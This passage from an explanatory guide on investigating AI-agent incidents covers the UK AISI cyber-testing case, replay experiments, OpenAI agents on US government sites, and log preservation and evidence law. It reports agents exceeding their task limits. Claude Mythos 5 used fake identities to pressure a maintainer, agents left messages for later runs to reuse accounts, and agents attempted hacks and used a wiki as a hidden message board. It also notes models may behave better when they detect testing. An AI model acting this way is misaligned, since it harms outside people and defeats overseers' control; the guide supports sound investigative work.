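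The investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone outside the test.

The activity had started on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The runs were also connected, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. A transcript from one of those later runs would show an agent using an account it had never created, so investigators had to read the transcripts of more than one run to explain it.

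AISI then looked for similar behaviour in older tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had so far scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages. It could do this only because it had kept the transcripts after the tests ended, when they had no obvious further use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, which matches AISI's total once the single GPT-5.6 Sol run is added. The agreement supports the count, but only weakly if both organisations worked from the same transcripts.

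### What replaying the scenario could show

The first investigation established what the agents did. AISI (2026) then examined how far the incident resulted from the model failing to respect the limits of its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in simulated copies of the original evaluation. The researchers observed what the model did, read its reasoning and asked it about the scope of its task.

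Mythos 5 again often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

The replays suggest that July's events were not a freak result. AISI had found that in some runs, misconfigured instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish without exceeding its task. This does not fully explain the agent's behavior, because it also went out of bounds in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

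A replay also lets investigators change one condition at a time. Suppose the benefits agency thinks a planted comment caused the agent to delete a folder, and runs the agent 40 times with the comment and 40 times without it. If the agent deletes the folder 12 times with the comment and never without it, the comment very probably makes deletion more likely. If the totals are 12 and 11, the agency should look for another cause.

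Replays are much worse at showing what the model believed was real in July. The people in a simulated copy are simulated, so the conclusion that they aren't real, which was false during the incident, becomes true. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Investigators should therefore not close an inquiry just because the agent wrote that it believed nobody was at risk.

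The same difficulty affects tests of newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. An agency that replaces a faulty agent's model and replays the incident should therefore not restore the old permissions just because the new model passes.

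### OpenAI's agents on US government websites

AISI ran the agents it investigated, so it already had the transcripts. US agencies did not already have transcripts when OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that its agents had interacted with government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported that the agents had accessed Census Bureau data and public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to SEC systems.

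OpenAI discovered this by reviewing its own agents' use of the internet during training and evaluation. Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI, used data it had come across on the open web. It found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. It also reported activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and five states, though it could not clearly attribute some of this to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

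| Who | Records available | What those records can establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents' instructions, outputs and tool calls | Why an agent visited a site and what it tried to do |
| The agency | Its web server, login and database logs | Which requests arrived, and whether they changed anything |
| Transluce | Traces left on the open web | Activity that the other two had not disclosed |

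The Education Department reviewed its systems and reported "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". An agency can reasonably reach that conclusion from its own logs, and it fits Transluce's finding that the attempt failed. But those logs would not normally contain the instructions an agent was given. They might not identify the company behind the agent either, because an agent can connect through rented servers that many customers use.

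In Huamani and Burke's account, neither discovery came from an agency's monitoring. That is not necessarily a failure, because an agent reading a public SEC page looks much like any other visitor, and OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research.

Agencies still depended on OpenAI to tell them about incidents, and its record was mixed. OpenAI investigated its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it a day later, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. It classed another case, in which agents used a German wiki as a message board, as misalignment, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company did not disclose this case for weeks. Satter and Seetharaman then reported that six groups of independent investigators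 had traced the agents' unsanctioned messages to more than ten other websites that OpenAI had not disclosed.

OpenAI has accepted that it needs to expand its disclosure practices for misalignment, and in September it introduced a framework for tracking and reporting such cases. The label a company gives an incident is a poor basis for deciding whether to notify an agency, because the agency needs to check the same logs whatever the label and may delete them while the company is deciding.

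### Access to suppliers' logs

Asking a company for logs after an incident may not work, even for a member of Congress. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI in August about the July incidents and asked for the logs. The company replied by referring him to a technical presentation at a security conference. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called that reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote a week later about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less auditable. These letters present one side of a dispute.

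A contract puts an agency in a much stronger position to get evidence from a supplier whose agents it uses. The agency needs traces sent to its own log store, and access to material that stays with the supplier, such as decisions by the supplier's safety filters, changes to the model and a list of supplier staff who viewed the agency's data. The contract should require the supplier to preserve this material soon after the agency gives notice, perhaps within four hours. It should also give inspectors general and outside investigators access to the material, and require the supplier to keep the exact model version available for replays.

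Inside Privacy notes that Directive 26-04 tells agencies to review their contracts for changes needed to comply, although it does not bind contractors directly. An agency could use the same round of amendments to add terms giving it access to agents' logs.

No contract would have helped the Education Department if the agents visited its site as outside users. Agencies need legal powers in such cases. An inspector general can subpoena documents from a company. Under the Stored Communications Act, a government body can also require a communications or remote computing provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while it seeks a court order or other legal process. It can renew the request once for another 90 days. This power may not cover a company's logs of its own test agents, since Congress wrote the Act with customers' communications in mind.

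### Preservation orders

A court can order a party to a case to keep records it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep its models' output logs, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this harmed users' privacy. Its duty under the order to preserve new output logs ended that September. An agency seeking an order for an agent's traces would do better to specify the agent, the dates and the types of record, because a narrow order is easier to defend and leaves investigators less to search.

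An agency that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it loses them and cannot replace them, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the agency, only with proof that the agency meant to deprive the other side of the records.

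For agents, this means somebody must be able to suspend automatic deletion at short notice. The hold has to cover the main log, memory stores, temporary containers and suppliers' copies. It must also stop anyone from destroying the keys to encrypted personal data in the traces.

### Investigators from outside the team

The people who run an agent know it best, but they may have set the permissions or written the instructions that caused the incident. They should explain the system to investigators but not control the evidence. At a US agency, the inspector general's office is a natural choice to lead a serious inquiry, if it has staff who can read agent traces. AISI, which has more of that expertise than most agencies, still planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

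Preparing records for outside review can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while assembling records to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

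That incident was about seven months old, so a six-month retention rule would have deleted its records. The first search had also covered only transcripts in which the company believed internet access was possible, so it missed those in which the company wrongly believed it was not. Investigators who do not share the operators' assumptions are more likely to ask for records outside the expected set.

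Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The second stage also relied on Claude to judge transcripts from Claude models, and models can share blind spots. An agency could plant invented incidents among its traces to measure what a scan misses, as it would with code reviewers.

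An outside investigator who receives only the records the operator selected can check the operator's reading of them but will probably not find an incident missing from them. METR has broader access under its agreement with Anthropic, which lets it see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information with it.

### Agent records in court

Most inquiries into agents will end in an internal report or a contract dispute. If an inquiry reaches a US federal court, whoever offers a record must first authenticate it by giving the court enough evidence to find that the record is what they say it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 lets them do this by describing the system that produced the record and showing that the system gives accurate results.

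Two provisions added in 2017 can spare the agency from calling a technician as a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic system produced a record and that the system is accurate. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copied data, usually stating that the copy's hash matches the original's. The agency must give the other side notice and a chance to object. At the benefits agency, the investigator's notes from 10:35 and the recipient's check at 10:45 would support such a certificate for the disk snapshot.

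An authenticated record can still be false or open to other objections, such as hearsay. The hearsay rule limits the use of people's out-of-court statements, and federal courts have generally treated purely automatic output as outside it. An agent's trace contains both. The gate's record of a refused request is automatic, but an official's typed reason for approving a change is a person's statement, so it needs an exception such as the one for business records.

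Evidence in which a machine draws a conclusion poses a harder problem. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and when the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. A court could then admit the evidence only if it rested on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

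The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, over the objection of the Justice Department's representative on the drafting committee. Comments closed on 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the ordinary timetable it could take effect no earlier than 1 December 2027, if the judiciary and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress does not intervene.

If the rule were in force, it would probably not cover an ordinary log line showing that the deployment service installed a package, because the line involves no expert judgement. It would probably cover an AI-written timeline concluding that a planted comment caused a deletion, and it might cover a program's conclusion from 80 replays. Even under the present rules, an agency that may need such findings in court should keep the original entries and have a human expert who can explain the analysis.

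Courts in England and Wales have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Hundreds of sub-postmasters were convicted, many based on faulty data from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. With an AI agent, the records most likely to reveal a fault may be on the supplier's servers, where a defendant is unlikely to find them without a court's help.
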